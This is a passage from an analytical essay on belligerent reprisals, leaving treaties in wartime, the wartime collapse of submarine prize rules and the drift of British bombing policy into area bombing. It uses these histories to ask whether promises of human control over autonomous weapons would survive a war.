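A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act in war, done to make an enemy stop its violations. That purpose distinguishes it from revenge. Unlike self-defence, it would be illegal if the enemy had not broken the law first. In both world wars, governments described attacks on merchant shipping and the bombing of cities as reprisals.

The law allows a reprisal only after the enemy has committed a serious violation. The government must first warn the enemy and try other ways to make it stop, and the reprisal must be in proportion to the original violation. Only the highest level of government may order one, so a brigade commander cannot, even after losing a company. The reprisal must end once the enemy complies.

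States have also banned reprisals against many targets. The 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibit them against the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the conventions, extended the ban to the civilian population as a whole, civilian objects, cultural sites, the natural environment, and things people need to survive, such as crops and waterworks. An article in the ILA Reporter treats the ban in the 1949 conventions as part of a wider change, in which states came to owe these promises to the international community and not only to each other.

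Britain did not fully accept that change. When it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it stated that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain would consider itself entitled to take measures that the protocol otherwise forbids. Its reservation in effect kept the old conditions for such measures. Britain would take them only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. They would be proportionate and would end when the violations did.

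The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, partly because of its bans on reprisals. The State Department's legal adviser argued in 1987 that giving up reprisals would remove a significant deterrent to deliberate enemy attacks on civilians. American military lawyers also warn that reprisals can harden the enemy's resolve and provoke further retaliation. Still, the United States does not accept that it is bound by the protocol's wider bans.

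None of these bans protects enemy soldiers who are still fighting, so a state can still argue that it may use a forbidden weapon against them in reprisal, unless the treaty on that weapon rules this out. The Chemical Weapons Convention does so for gas with the phrase "never under any circumstances".

### Leaving a treaty during a war

A government can also avoid these arguments by giving formal notice that it is leaving the treaty, which lawyers call denunciation. Under *Laws and Customs of War on Land*, denunciation takes effect one year after notice, even if the state is at war. A government that gave notice in the first month of a four-year war would be free of the treaty for about the last three years.

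The 1929 Geneva Conventions stopped states from leaving during a war by delaying the effect of a wartime denunciation until peace. The 1949 conventions kept the delay but are less clear about a state that gives notice shortly before a war begins. The ICRC's *Article 62* (2017), a commentary on the denunciation clause, argues that such a state should stay bound too. It adds that no state has ever denounced one of the 1949 conventions, and that a state that did would still have to obey customary law. The commentary also states that an enemy's material breach does not end treaties of a humanitarian character.

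States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). Under Article 9, a state that denounces the convention stays bound for a year after giving notice. If it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict or occupation ends, and in any case until protected persons have gone home. A state that gave notice in January and went to war in November would remain bound throughout the war. The Chemical Weapons Convention is easier to leave, because a party can withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

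Article 9 would apply to a protocol on autonomous weapons if states annexed it to the 1980 convention, because each protocol is an integral part of the convention for the states that accept it. So would Article 7, which keeps the parties bound towards each other when one belligerent has not joined. The protocol would enter into force six months after 20 states had accepted it, but no state would have to do so. The convention does not forbid reservations. When the United States joined the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use them against military targets among civilians if it judged that this would cause fewer casualties than other weapons.

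These rules would therefore apply to the "instrument" that states agreed in November 2026 to elaborate if it became a protocol, but not if it became a separate political document. A government could not leave a protocol during a war, but it could still leave well before it expected to fight, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states did with the landmine treaty.

### What may a state do if its enemy drops human control?

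Suppose states A and B are at war, and A sends out drones that choose their own targets and attack them with nobody able to intervene. B has similar drones but promised before the war that a person would approve every attack. B's lawful choices depend on the form of that promise.

If the restraint was only B's own policy, B may change or waive it immediately, subject to its domestic law, without showing that A had done anything wrong. The general law of war would still apply, so B could not use drones that were unable to tell soldiers from civilians, or send any drones where they would cause excessive civilian harm.

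A political declaration would leave B almost as free, though it might have to explain itself to the other states that had endorsed it. The narrow exception is that B would be legally bound if it had clearly intended its promise as a legal commitment. On that basis, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere had become legally binding. The 2023 declaration on military AI is not a legal commitment.

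Now suppose B had accepted a protocol to the 1980 convention requiring human approval, and A had never joined. The protocol would not bind B toward A unless A accepted and applied its rules, so B could immediately let its drones attack A's forces without that approval. If A had an ally, C, that was a party, B would still need human approval for attacks on C's forces. If A's and C's ships sailed together in a crowded strait, B's drones would have to tell them apart before B could let the drones choose a target.

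B would have the least freedom if A had joined the protocol and then broken it. B could not leave until the war ended, and it could not plead necessity unless the protocol allowed it. B might argue that A's breach had suspended the protocol, but that argument would fail if the protocol counted as a humanitarian treaty. If B had joined with a reciprocity reservation, A's breach would release B.

Without a reservation, B's remaining option would be a reprisal. Its government would have to satisfy itself that A's drones were choosing their own targets, warn A, and wait to see whether A stopped. It could then authorise autonomous attacks on A's forces, in proportion to the violation, until A restored human control. If the protocol prohibited such weapons "under any circumstances", this reprisal would also be prohibited, and B's operators would still have to approve each attack while A's drones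 attacked without human approval.

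## Why did the rules for submarines fail in both world wars?

The prize rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and to bring the crew to safety before sinking it. In both world wars, the attacks on merchant ships that governments called reprisals broke these rules. Germany abandoned the rules for its submarines in 1915, returned to them under American pressure and abandoned them again in 1917. Between the wars, almost every naval power accepted them in writing, with no expiry date. Germany gradually loosened them from September 1939, and the United States discarded them within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Some writers on autonomous weapons expect governments to abandon promises of human control in wartime too.

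### Why the rules endangered submarines

A cruiser could obey the prize rules at little risk. It was faster and better armed than almost any merchant ship, so most merchant captains stopped when they saw one. It carried enough sailors to search the cargo and sail a captured ship to port. If its commander decided to sink the ship instead, he could take the crew aboard.

A German submarine, or U-boat, of 1915 had a crew of about 35 and no room for prisoners. It was safest when hidden, but it could not hide while it stopped a ship and waited for the people on board to get into their boats. A single shell hole could prevent it from diving again, so one gun on a freighter might sink a submarine, though a cruiser could ignore such a gun.

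Britain exploited this weakness. It armed merchant ships, which the law had long allowed to defend themselves, and in February 1915 the Admiralty told their captains to steer straight at any submarine that threatened them. The navy also sent out decoys, later known as Q-ships, which looked like shabby freighters but carried hidden guns. Part of the crew would row away, pretending to panic, and the gunners would open fire once the submarine came close. In August 1915 the U-27 had stopped a steamer and let its crew take to the boats when the decoy Baralong approached under an American flag. The Baralong raised the British flag and sank the U-27, and the Baralong's crew shot German sailors who were trying to save themselves.

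Decoys sank only about a dozen U-boats in the whole war, but because of them U-boat captains could no longer trust a harmless-looking ship. The captains who gave a warning ran the greatest risk.

### The first collapse

From the autumn of 1914 Britain stopped ships bound for Germany far from the German coast, and it widened the list of goods it would seize until it included food. The United States, the strongest neutral, protested but did little more. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone, where its U-boats would sink enemy merchant ships without warning and neutral ships would sail at their own risk. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper by an American army colonel, describes how Germany justified this as a reprisal for the blockade and as a military necessity, and implied that a new kind of vessel called for a new reading of old law.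 Britain responded in March by stopping all German trade, which it also called a reprisal.

On 7 May 1915 a U-boat torpedoed the British liner Lusitania off Ireland, killing about 1,200 people, 128 of them American. President Wilson protested, and Germany secretly told its captains to spare large liners. In August another U-boat sank the liner Arabic, again killing Americans. Germany then promised not to sink liners without warning unless they resisted or tried to escape. In March 1916 a U-boat torpedoed the Sussex, a French ferry in the Channel, and Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. In May Germany extended its promise to all merchant ships, but reserved the right to reconsider if Washington did not make Britain obey the law as well.

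The Sussex pledge held for about nine months. In the last four, from October 1916 to January 1917, U-boats sank more than 300,000 tons of shipping a month while mostly following the prize rules. But Germany was going hungry and its army could not win on land. On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, sent the high command a calculation of what the U-boats could do if they stopped giving warnings.

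Holtzendorff estimated that Britain depended on about 10.75 million tons of shipping. He thought U-boats could sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away at least two-fifths of the neutral ships, cutting traffic to and from Britain by 39 per cent after five months. Because the last wheat harvest had been poor, he believed Britain would have to make peace before the next one. He expected the United States to declare war, but too late to matter. The Kaiser approved the plan on 9 January 1917, and the campaign began on 1 February.

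The U-boats sank more than Holtzendorff had forecast, about 650,000 tons a month from February to June, with a peak of roughly 860,000 in April. But Britain kept fighting. It rationed shipping space, ploughed up pasture to grow grain and, from May, organised ocean convoys, which lost fewer than one ship in a hundred to U-boats. The United States declared war on 6 April, and about two million American soldiers had reached France by the armistice. Holtzendorff had misjudged how Britain would adapt and how soon American help would count. Germany's leaders gave up the restraint because they believed that doing so would win the war, but the decision probably contributed to Germany's defeat.

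### A rule with no expiry date

The victors tried to restore the prize rules after the war. A treaty drafted in Washington in 1922 would have let states punish a captain who broke them as if he were a pirate, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 was more successful. Its Article 22, reproduced in lagen.nu's *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments, 1930* (1930), required submarines to follow the same rules as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

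Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. To bring in more countries, governments copied it word for word into a separate Protocol that November. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed on 6 November, and Germany joined on 23 November, according to the UK government's *Submarine Warfare 1936 Status list*. The Soviet Union followed in February 1937. By July 1938, 37 countries had joined the 11 original signatories, a minister told the British parliament (Hansard, 1938).

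Some politicians doubted that the rules would last. In June 1935 Germany told Britain that it would accept them whether or not other powers did. The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan then asked whether a nation on the verge of defeat would keep to the rules if it could win by breaking them (Hansard, 1935). The First Lord of the Admiralty replied that such thinking was "a policy of despair" and would mean that no treaty could be made with anyone.

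Naval officers objected on more practical grounds. Article 22 protected armed and unarmed merchant ships equally, so a submarine still had to surface in front of a ship that might have a gun. Hyman Rickover, a young officer who later led the building of America's nuclear submarines, predicted in a September 1935 article that navies would ignore the rule for that reason. HistoryNet describes the article in *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the naval historian Joel Holwitt.

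### Germany loosens the rule again

Germany entered the Second World War with orders to obey the prize rules. On the first evening of the war with Britain, the U-30 broke them by torpedoing the liner Athenia, apparently because its captain mistook it for an armed warship. More than 100 people died, and Hitler ordered his navy to leave passenger ships alone. The navy then widened the list of ships its captains could attack without warning. Most of the steps appear in the Nuremberg judgment on Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, which the French history website PHDN reproduces:

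- early in the war: ships in convoy, and ships that refused to stop or used their radios on sighting a submarine;
- 21 September 1939: any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel;
- 17 October: all enemy merchant ships;
- 1 January 1940: Greek ships around the British Isles, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel;
- 6 January: all ships in a defined part of the North Sea;
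- 18 January: ships near enemy coasts, wherever Germany could pretend that a mine had sunk them;
- 17 August: all ships in a large zone around the British Isles.

The early steps had a reasonable military case. The Admiralty had armed British merchant ships, told them to report the position of any submarine they saw and, on 1 October 1939, announced that they had orders to ram U-boats if they could. A freighter that did these things was helping the navy hunt submarines. That argument did not apply to a neutral ship that happened to enter a forbidden area.

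The order of 18 January exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships, so German captains could still tell ships apart when their government wanted them to. The exemptions protected the neutrals that were most dangerous for Germany to provoke. The pretence about mines served a similar purpose. Dönitz's lawyer told the court that the aim was to leave the enemy uncertain which weapon had caused its losses, according to Harvard Law School's *Transcript for IMT* (1946).

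### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States went to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, and its leaders condemned the practice for the next two decades. On 7 December 1941, less than five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan".

Holwitt (2009), himself a submariner, concludes in *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* that the navy did not make the decision "on a whim or in reprisal", although the speed of the order makes it look like an act of anger. He traced a year of planning. In December 1940 a new war plan let fleet commanders bar merchant ships from declared areas, but they could only capture ships that entered, not sink them. Two months later Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet,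 that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas, which removed most of the difference between a freighter and a warship.

In March 1941 the Naval War College recommended unrestricted warfare. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on naval policy, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the paper and had it passed on to Hart, according to *Execute Against Japan*, another review of Holwitt's book (Wisecup, 2010). By September Stark and his chief planner had decided to order unrestricted warfare as soon as war began, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would let them call it a reprisal. On 27 November Stark told Hart to expect the order.

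American leaders had a strong strategic reason to order unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Their plans put the defeat of Germany first, which left too few ships for an early advance across the Pacific. Japan imported most of its raw materials by sea, so submarines could hurt it while the rest of the fleet was on the defensive. Japan also gave Washington a legal excuse within minutes of the Pearl Harbor attack, when one of its submarines sank the unarmed merchant ship Cynthia Olson. American leaders probably did not know this when they sent the order, and they had not planned to rely on such an excuse.

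It is unclear whether any civilian approved the decision. Wisecup writes that Stark did not ask the State Department before the war because he knew it would never agree. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark discussed the order with President Roosevelt or the navy secretary, and considers this apparent lack of consultation a serious breach of civilian control. Hoffman, in *America Adapting*, says that Stark did confer with Roosevelt before issuing the order. The HistoryNet reviewer accepts that there is no written evidence but doubts that Roosevelt, who followed small naval details and liked to be able to deny things, knew nothing of the order. The reviewer also rejects Holwitt's claim that Hart issued his own order three hours before Stark's, because the original message form shows that Hart waited.

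The US Navy never changed its written rules to permit unrestricted submarine warfare. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorising it to ignore them. In April 1944, after more than two years of unrestricted warfare, the navy reissued its legal instructions to officers, under which Article 22 still bound American submarines.

Captains were therefore under orders to break the old rule and had no new one to replace it. Slade Cutter sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, with no survivors, and was so disgusted that he asked the commander of the Pacific submarines what to do about such boats. The commander told him to let his conscience be his guide. In January 1943 Dudley Morton, the most admired captain in the force, had his crew fire on the lifeboats of a sunken transport. He thought the men in the water were Japanese troops on their way to fight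 Americans, but many were Indian prisoners of war. The sinking, the gunfire and fighting among the survivors killed 195 Indians and 87 Japanese. Holwitt blames the shooting on the lack of limits, but acknowledges that Morton might have fired anyway.

The navy could change the order in an afternoon, but it took almost two years to carry it out well. Commanders had trained to fight warships, and many believed that other navies would hunt them as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. They were also cautious because peacetime exercises had exaggerated how easily aircraft could spot them. The navy removed about 30 per cent of its submarine captains in 1942. Its torpedoes often failed to explode, a fault unrelated to the treaty that engineers did not fully fix until October 1943. American submarines sank 180 ships in 1942 and 603 in 1944. Japan had started the war with 6.3 million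 tons of merchant shipping. By the end, the submarines had sunk 4.8 million tons and cut off much of the country's food and nearly all its oil.

### The judgment on Dönitz

In 1946 the Nuremberg judges held that the 1936 Protocol was still law, even though both sides had broken it. They declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed those ships and made them part of its naval intelligence network. But they found that he had broken the Protocol by sinking neutral ships in the zones Germany had declared. The states that wrote the Protocol knew that both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and they made no exception for them.

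Dönitz's orders not to rescue survivors also broke the submarine rules. He argued that rescue would have endangered his submarines. The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew was not allowed to sink the ship and should let it pass "harmless before his periscope" (text on PHDN).

But the judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years on other grounds and added nothing for these breaches. They cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited written evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day at war. Nimitz also stated that his country would probably fight the same way in a future naval war.

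The Protocol remains in force. In 1994 a group of legal and naval experts restated the law in the San Remo Manual, which is not a treaty. It keeps the prize rules but allows a submarine to attack enemy merchant ships on sight if they carry military supplies, sail under naval escort or are armed well enough to damage a warship. These exceptions would have made many of the attacks in both world wars lawful, but not the sinking of every ship in a zone.

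### What explains the two collapses?

Holwitt puts much of the blame on the treaties, which left merchant ships free to arm and so, in his view, made it impossible for submarines to follow the prize rules. Armed merchant ships were a real danger to submarines, but "impossible" is too strong. In late 1916, U-boats were sinking about half as much per month as they would in the unrestricted campaign, mostly while following the rules. By 1939, radios and aircraft had made it far more dangerous for submarines to stay on the surface. Even then, as the Nuremberg judges pointed out, a submarine could obey the rules by leaving merchant ships alone.

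For the Americans, leaving merchant ships alone would have meant giving up the campaign. Under their pre-war doctrine, submarines were not to try to stop a lone merchant ship, because it might be armed. They could make surprise attacks only on convoys, troopships and ships that were clearly armed. Japan did not organise regular convoys until March 1944, so under these rules most of its merchant ships could have sailed past American submarines unharmed for more than two years.

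Retaliation explains the rules' collapse in Europe better than their collapse in the Pacific. In 1915 each side defended its latest measure as a reply to the other's, and in 1939 British policies of arming merchant ships and ramming submarines gave Germany reasons for its first steps away from the rules. But German leaders based their most important decision, in January 1917, on a calculation about tonnage, and in the Pacific Stark had decided not to wait for a provocation.

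Military advantage explains all these decisions, if avoiding new enemies counts as an advantage. Germany held back in 1915 and 1916 because it feared American intervention, and stopped holding back when its leaders judged that Britain would fall first. In January 1940 it again spared the ships of powerful neutrals while sinking Greek ones. By December 1941 no remaining neutral could have punished the United States for breaking the rule. Bevan had asked about a nation on the verge of defeat, but the United States broke the rule on its first day in the war, when it had lost ships but was nowhere near defeat.

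Planning affected how the rule ended more than whether it ended. Without Stark's preparations, the navy might have taken weeks to issue the order, and the president and State Department might have argued over it. Holwitt thinks the United States would eventually have adopted unrestricted submarine warfare even without them. This can't be tested, but he is probably right, because the military benefit was so large.

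### Would human control go the same way?

Lin (2017) argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that navies ignored humanitarian limits on submarines when those limits made the submarines less effective, and that the laws of war could be ignored in the same way once AI-enabled weapons are widespread. When asked whether any standard of human control would hold against an equally strong enemy that used fully autonomous weapons, Peter Singer, a specialist on the future of war, drew a parallel with submarines (New America, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*).

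Bell concludes from the submarine case that war can push states to abandon their norms and that vague principles cannot regulate a new weapon. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, but the second fits the case poorly because Article 22 was much more precise than any current promise about autonomous weapons. It specified what a captain had to do before firing and when a lifeboat counted as safe. It had a gap over armed ships, but the American order covered unarmed ones as well. If a precise treaty that bound every major naval power could fail so completely, a directive that requires "appropriate" judgment is even more vulnerable.

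An article in E-International Relations, an online publication, argues more hopefully that navies often use a new weapon first and accept limits later, and that after two world wars the law made submarine warfare more restrained. The San Remo Manual gives this some support. But no two great powers have fought a long war at sea since 1945, so the restraint hasn't been tested in the kind of war in which the rules failed twice. Holwitt believes that unrestricted submarine warfare is here to stay.

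The analogy is weaker here because following the prize rules was more dangerous than keeping human control usually is. The prize rules put a submarine and its crew at risk each time it stopped a ship. A rule that a person must approve each attack mainly slows the attack and makes the weapon depend on a communications link. If the enemy jams the link to an uncrewed drone, the side that obeys the rule may lose the drone and miss the target, but it does not usually lose a crew. The danger is closer to what submariners faced when seconds decide whether people live, as when dozens of missiles approach a ship. Engineers can also reduce the disadvantages of human control with links that are harder to jam, whereas no equipment of the time could have made it safe for a submarine to surface beside an armed freighter.

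Other differences make human control look more fragile than the prize rules. When a U-boat sank a liner without warning, survivors and neutral governments knew within days. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn that a drone had chosen its own target. The United States was also a powerful defender of the prize rules, which protected its citizens and trade. Human control mainly protects soldiers and civilians in the war zone, so a strong neutral would have less reason to threaten war over it.

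However, commanders have a selfish reason to keep human control that admirals never had for keeping the prize rules. When a navy stopped giving warnings, the captain of each submarine could still decide what to attack. But an army that stops approving its drones' attacks gives up some control over its own weapons, which may then hit its own troops or start a fight its government did not want. This reason will weaken as commanders come to trust the software.

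## How did promises to spare cities end in firebombing?

The submarine rules had the force of a treaty, but no treaty in force when the Second World War began dealt specifically with bombing from the air, though governments had promised several times to spare civilians. Within six years British bombers had burned out much of Hamburg, and American bombers had done the same to Tokyo. Britain never openly withdrew its promise. Its leaders kept talking about military objectives but widened the term until it covered a whole town.

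### Promises with little law behind them

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Most wanted to renew the ban in 1907, but France and Germany refused, according to an essay on the ICRC blog. Peter Gray, a retired air commodore, explains in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off* that none of the four Central Powers ratified the new version, so it had no binding force in the First World War. The Hague rules on land warfare also forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", but governments disagreed about whether a town with a few guns or an arms factory counted as undefended. German air raids on Britain during the war killed about 1,400 people.

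Jurists from six countries drafted a full set of rules for air warfare at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23, but no government ratified them. Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Article 24 listed permitted targets, such as troops, arms factories and military transport routes. Crews had to leave an arms factory alone if they could not attack it without indiscriminately bombing the housing around it. Near the front line, however, they could bomb a town if the enemy forces in it were important enough to justify the danger to civilians.

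In June 1938, after air raids on cities in Spain and China, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the British parliament that three principles of international law already applied to bombing. Deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, targets had to be military objectives that a crew could identify, and crews had to take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby (parliamentary record, quoted in Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — II*). That September the League of Nations Assembly, with 49 states represented, adopted much the same principles and called for detailed regulations. Nobody had written any by March 1939, when a minister told parliament that practical steps were "under consideration" (Hansard, 1939).

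On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments concerned to declare that they would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities. The telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (1939), made each government's promise conditional on all its opponents following the same rules. Britain and France accepted that day. Hitler told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he had ordered his air force to attack only military objectives, but threatened devastating retaliation if the enemy fought by other methods, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939).

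### Warsaw, Rotterdam and the Ruhr

A British minister later told parliament that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on the day of Roosevelt's appeal (Hansard, 1943). Germany argued that the law protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest a more practical reason for Germany's lack of restraint: Poland could hardly retaliate. Bombing and shelling killed an estimated 18,000 to 25,000 civilians in Warsaw before the city surrendered at the end of the month.

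Britain had stronger reasons to hold back. Germany had more bombers, and Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that would attack Germany, needed its experienced crews to train new ones. In the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, Webster and Frankland (1961) call the restraint "a matter of expediency as much as of morality". Some senior officers thought the bombing of Poland had released Britain from its promise, but at first Britain bombed only German warships and dropped leaflets on German towns.

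Meanwhile, British planners were preparing to attack power stations and other industrial targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. They knew that many civilians would die, so a paper that the War Cabinet approved in October 1939 called for similar German action beforehand to justify the attack, such as unrestricted bombing of France or heavy civilian casualties in Belgium. The planners had chosen their target and the kind of provocation that would excuse attacking it months before any provocation came.

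Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. On 14 May its bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. The War Cabinet authorised attacks east of the Rhine the next day, and 99 bombers set out that night for oil plants and railways in the Ruhr.

Scharre and Lamberth think the bombing of Rotterdam changed the British position. The historian Richard Overy attributes the change to the desperate state of the battle in France, according to a Times Higher Education review of his book *The Bombing War*. The planning documents support Overy's account. Britain had told the French in October 1939 that it would use its bombers if a German offensive looked likely to be decisive, and orders of 13 April 1940 already named oil plants and rail yards in the Ruhr as targets if Germany invaded the Low Countries. Rotterdam made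 the change easier to defend, but the defeat in France would probably have led to it anyway.

### London and Berlin in August 1940

Both sides still claimed to be attacking military targets that summer. Hitler ordered the Luftwaffe, the German air force, to attack England's aircraft, airfields and aircraft factories, and kept the decision on "terror attacks" for himself. On the night of 24 August several German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night. Hitler then publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and on 7 September the Luftwaffe began the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London.

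Scharre and Lamberth argue that restraint collapsed in these two weeks through accident, miscalculation and emotion. In their account, each government believed it was retaliating, and neither had suddenly concluded that it would gain from bombing civilians. The order of events on the German side supports them. Hitler had held back from terror attacks on London, and he announced the change as a response to the British raids. Yet some German commanders wanted to attack London because they expected the RAF to use up its remaining fighters defending it. The Berlin raids may therefore have brought forward a campaign that Germany would have begun anyway.

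The August raids explain less on the British side. Bomber Command had been attacking targets in German towns at night since May, and it had a poor idea of where its bombs were landing. After the first Berlin raid, Winston Churchill, now prime minister, suggested spreading bombs as widely as possible over German cities, but the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, refused. In their orders of 21 September, two weeks into the Blitz, they still gave priority to oil. They did allow attacks on Berlin to cause "the greatest possible disturbance" to its people and industry, although they thought the city had no targets that mattered to their main plans.

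The German raids made British leaders keener to hit back. Webster and Frankland, the official historians, stress that prominent members of the War Cabinet were eager to retaliate in kind, and that civilian ministers pushed for this before the air marshals did. But they also judge that the limits of night bombing alone would have made attacks on whole towns inevitable. If they are right, the August raids affected when Britain began these attacks more than whether it did.

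### Bombers that could not find their targets

The RAF had planned to attack factories by daylight. In December 1939 it twice sent small formations of bombers over the North Sea by day, and German fighters destroyed half of the aircraft each time. Bomber Command turned to flying at night, when fighters could rarely find its aircraft, but its crews also struggled to find their targets. In March 1940 it sent 50 bombers to attack a seaplane base on the island of Sylt, chosen because no civilians lived close by. Forty-one crews claimed to have bombed the base, but photographs showed no damage.

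In June 1940 the Air Staff told crews who could not see an oil plant or aircraft factory to attack any target that was lit up or otherwise identifiable. In the same orders, it warned that night bombing must not "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action". By October Sir Richard Peirse, the new head of Bomber Command, privately estimated that only one aircraft in five found its target on longer raids, and one in three on shorter ones.

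In August 1941 a civil servant named Butt finished examining more than 600 photographs that British bomber crews had taken on night raids in June and July. He found that only a third of the crews recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The share was two-fifths under a full moon, one-fifteenth with no moon, and one-tenth over the Ruhr, where haze and guns made the work harder. A crew that came within five miles could still have dropped its bombs in a field, since a circle with that radius covers more than 75 square miles.

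Peirse did not believe the figures. His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, pointed out that the weather had been unusually bad and suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. These objections could explain part of the result, but they could hardly account for a failure on that scale. On 1 October 1941, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, people reported British aircraft over 27 other towns, some of them more than 100 miles away.

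Under the principles of 1938, crews who could not identify a military target should not have bombed. The Air Staff looked for ways to improve accuracy, and a radio aid called Gee was nearly ready, but in the meantime the Air Staff gave crews bigger targets.

### How a town became a military objective

British thinking began to change more than a year before the Butt report. In July 1940 Sir Charles Portal, who then ran Bomber Command, complained that the aircraft factories on his target list were in thinly populated country, so bombs that missed would "hit nothing else of importance". Portal was now treating harm to people near a target, which crews had to try to avoid under the 1938 principles, as a reason to choose one target over another.

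In September Portal proposed answering each indiscriminate German raid with an indiscriminate raid on a town from a list of 20 in Germany. If ministers did not want to announce such a policy, he suggested attacking a place such as Essen, where the whole town could "for practical purposes be regarded as a military objective". Essen contained the enormous Krupp arms works, but by Portal's definition the homes of its workers were also part of the target.

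Portal became head of the RAF in October 1940. His staff drafted orders to attack 20 or 30 German towns, chosen partly for the "military objectives" they contained. Somebody then crossed out the word "military". The final orders, of 30 October, kept oil as the first choice in good conditions. At other times, the first crews were to start fires in a town and later crews were to bomb those fires to stop firemen putting them out. Webster and Frankland date the official end of the "fiction" about military objectives to these orders. In practice the RAF had adopted area bombing, which treats a whole built-up district as the target.

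The British first made a city itself the target when they bombed Mannheim on 16 December, the historian Tami Biddle explains in an interview, *Morality of British area bombing*. The raid followed the German attack on Coventry a month earlier, which had killed more than 500 people. Biddle thinks the Mannheim raid reflected both an admission that the RAF could do little else and a wish to retaliate in kind.

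Orders in 1941 returned to precision bombing several times, until Butt's findings made it hard to defend. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular, of the industrial workers". Because the attached list of towns mentioned the industries in each, Portal worried that the order might be misread. He wrote the next day that crews should aim at "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories".

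The government did not fully debate this order before it went out. The cabinet's Defence Committee had accepted area bombing in principle in 1941, but it never ruled on the paper behind the new policy. A month after the order went out, the deputies of the three service chiefs officially did not know what it contained. Arthur Harris, whom many people blame for area bombing, took over Bomber Command eight days after the order. Gray rightly says that the RAF moved to area bombing step by step and had gone much of the way before Harris arrived.

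Ministers continued to use the old language in public. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, told the House of Commons in March 1943 that Bomber Command's targets were always military, though bombing them at night necessarily meant bombing the area around them. An MP who remembered Chamberlain's principles could have taken this to mean they still applied, even though some crews had orders to aim at the middle of residential districts.

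### A force too large to give up

The Air Staff wanted 4,000 heavy bombers. In September 1941 its planners calculated that such a force could wreck 43 German towns with a total of 15 million inhabitants. They based the estimate on the damage at Coventry and assumed that a town would not recover after six raids on that scale. Portal told Churchill that the force could break Germany in six months.

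Churchill replied that the effects of bombing had turned out to be greatly exaggerated and that German raids had only strengthened the British people. Portal had little evidence against this. He answered that the government had made bombing central to its strategy since the fall of France and had already planned war production around it. He added that if Churchill no longer believed in bombing, he would need a new strategy at once. Churchill kept his doubts but assured Portal that the bomber programme would continue.

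Britain had no other way to attack Germany directly at the time. In an interview for *Area bombing*, Overy describes a "moral expediency" that followed British defeats on land, when leaders asked what they could still do and concluded they could bomb cities. This explains the choice well for 1940 and most of 1941, but is less convincing after December 1941, when both the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany.

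In February 1942 Sir Stafford Cripps, a senior minister, told parliament that the bombing policy dated from the time when Britain fought alone and was now under review. RAF officers in Washington asked for a public statement of support for the policy, fearing that the Americans would build fewer bombers. The Air Staff assured them that nobody could now reverse it without disrupting the whole war production programme. The investment in bombers made attacks on towns much harder to stop, though it did not cause the first ones.

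Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), provided new figures in March. He estimated that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless. If the 10,000 bombers Britain expected to build by mid-1943 dropped half their loads on the 58 largest German towns, about a third of the German population would lose their homes. He thought this would break their spirit, and remarked that people seemed to mind losing a house more than a relative.

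### Hamburg

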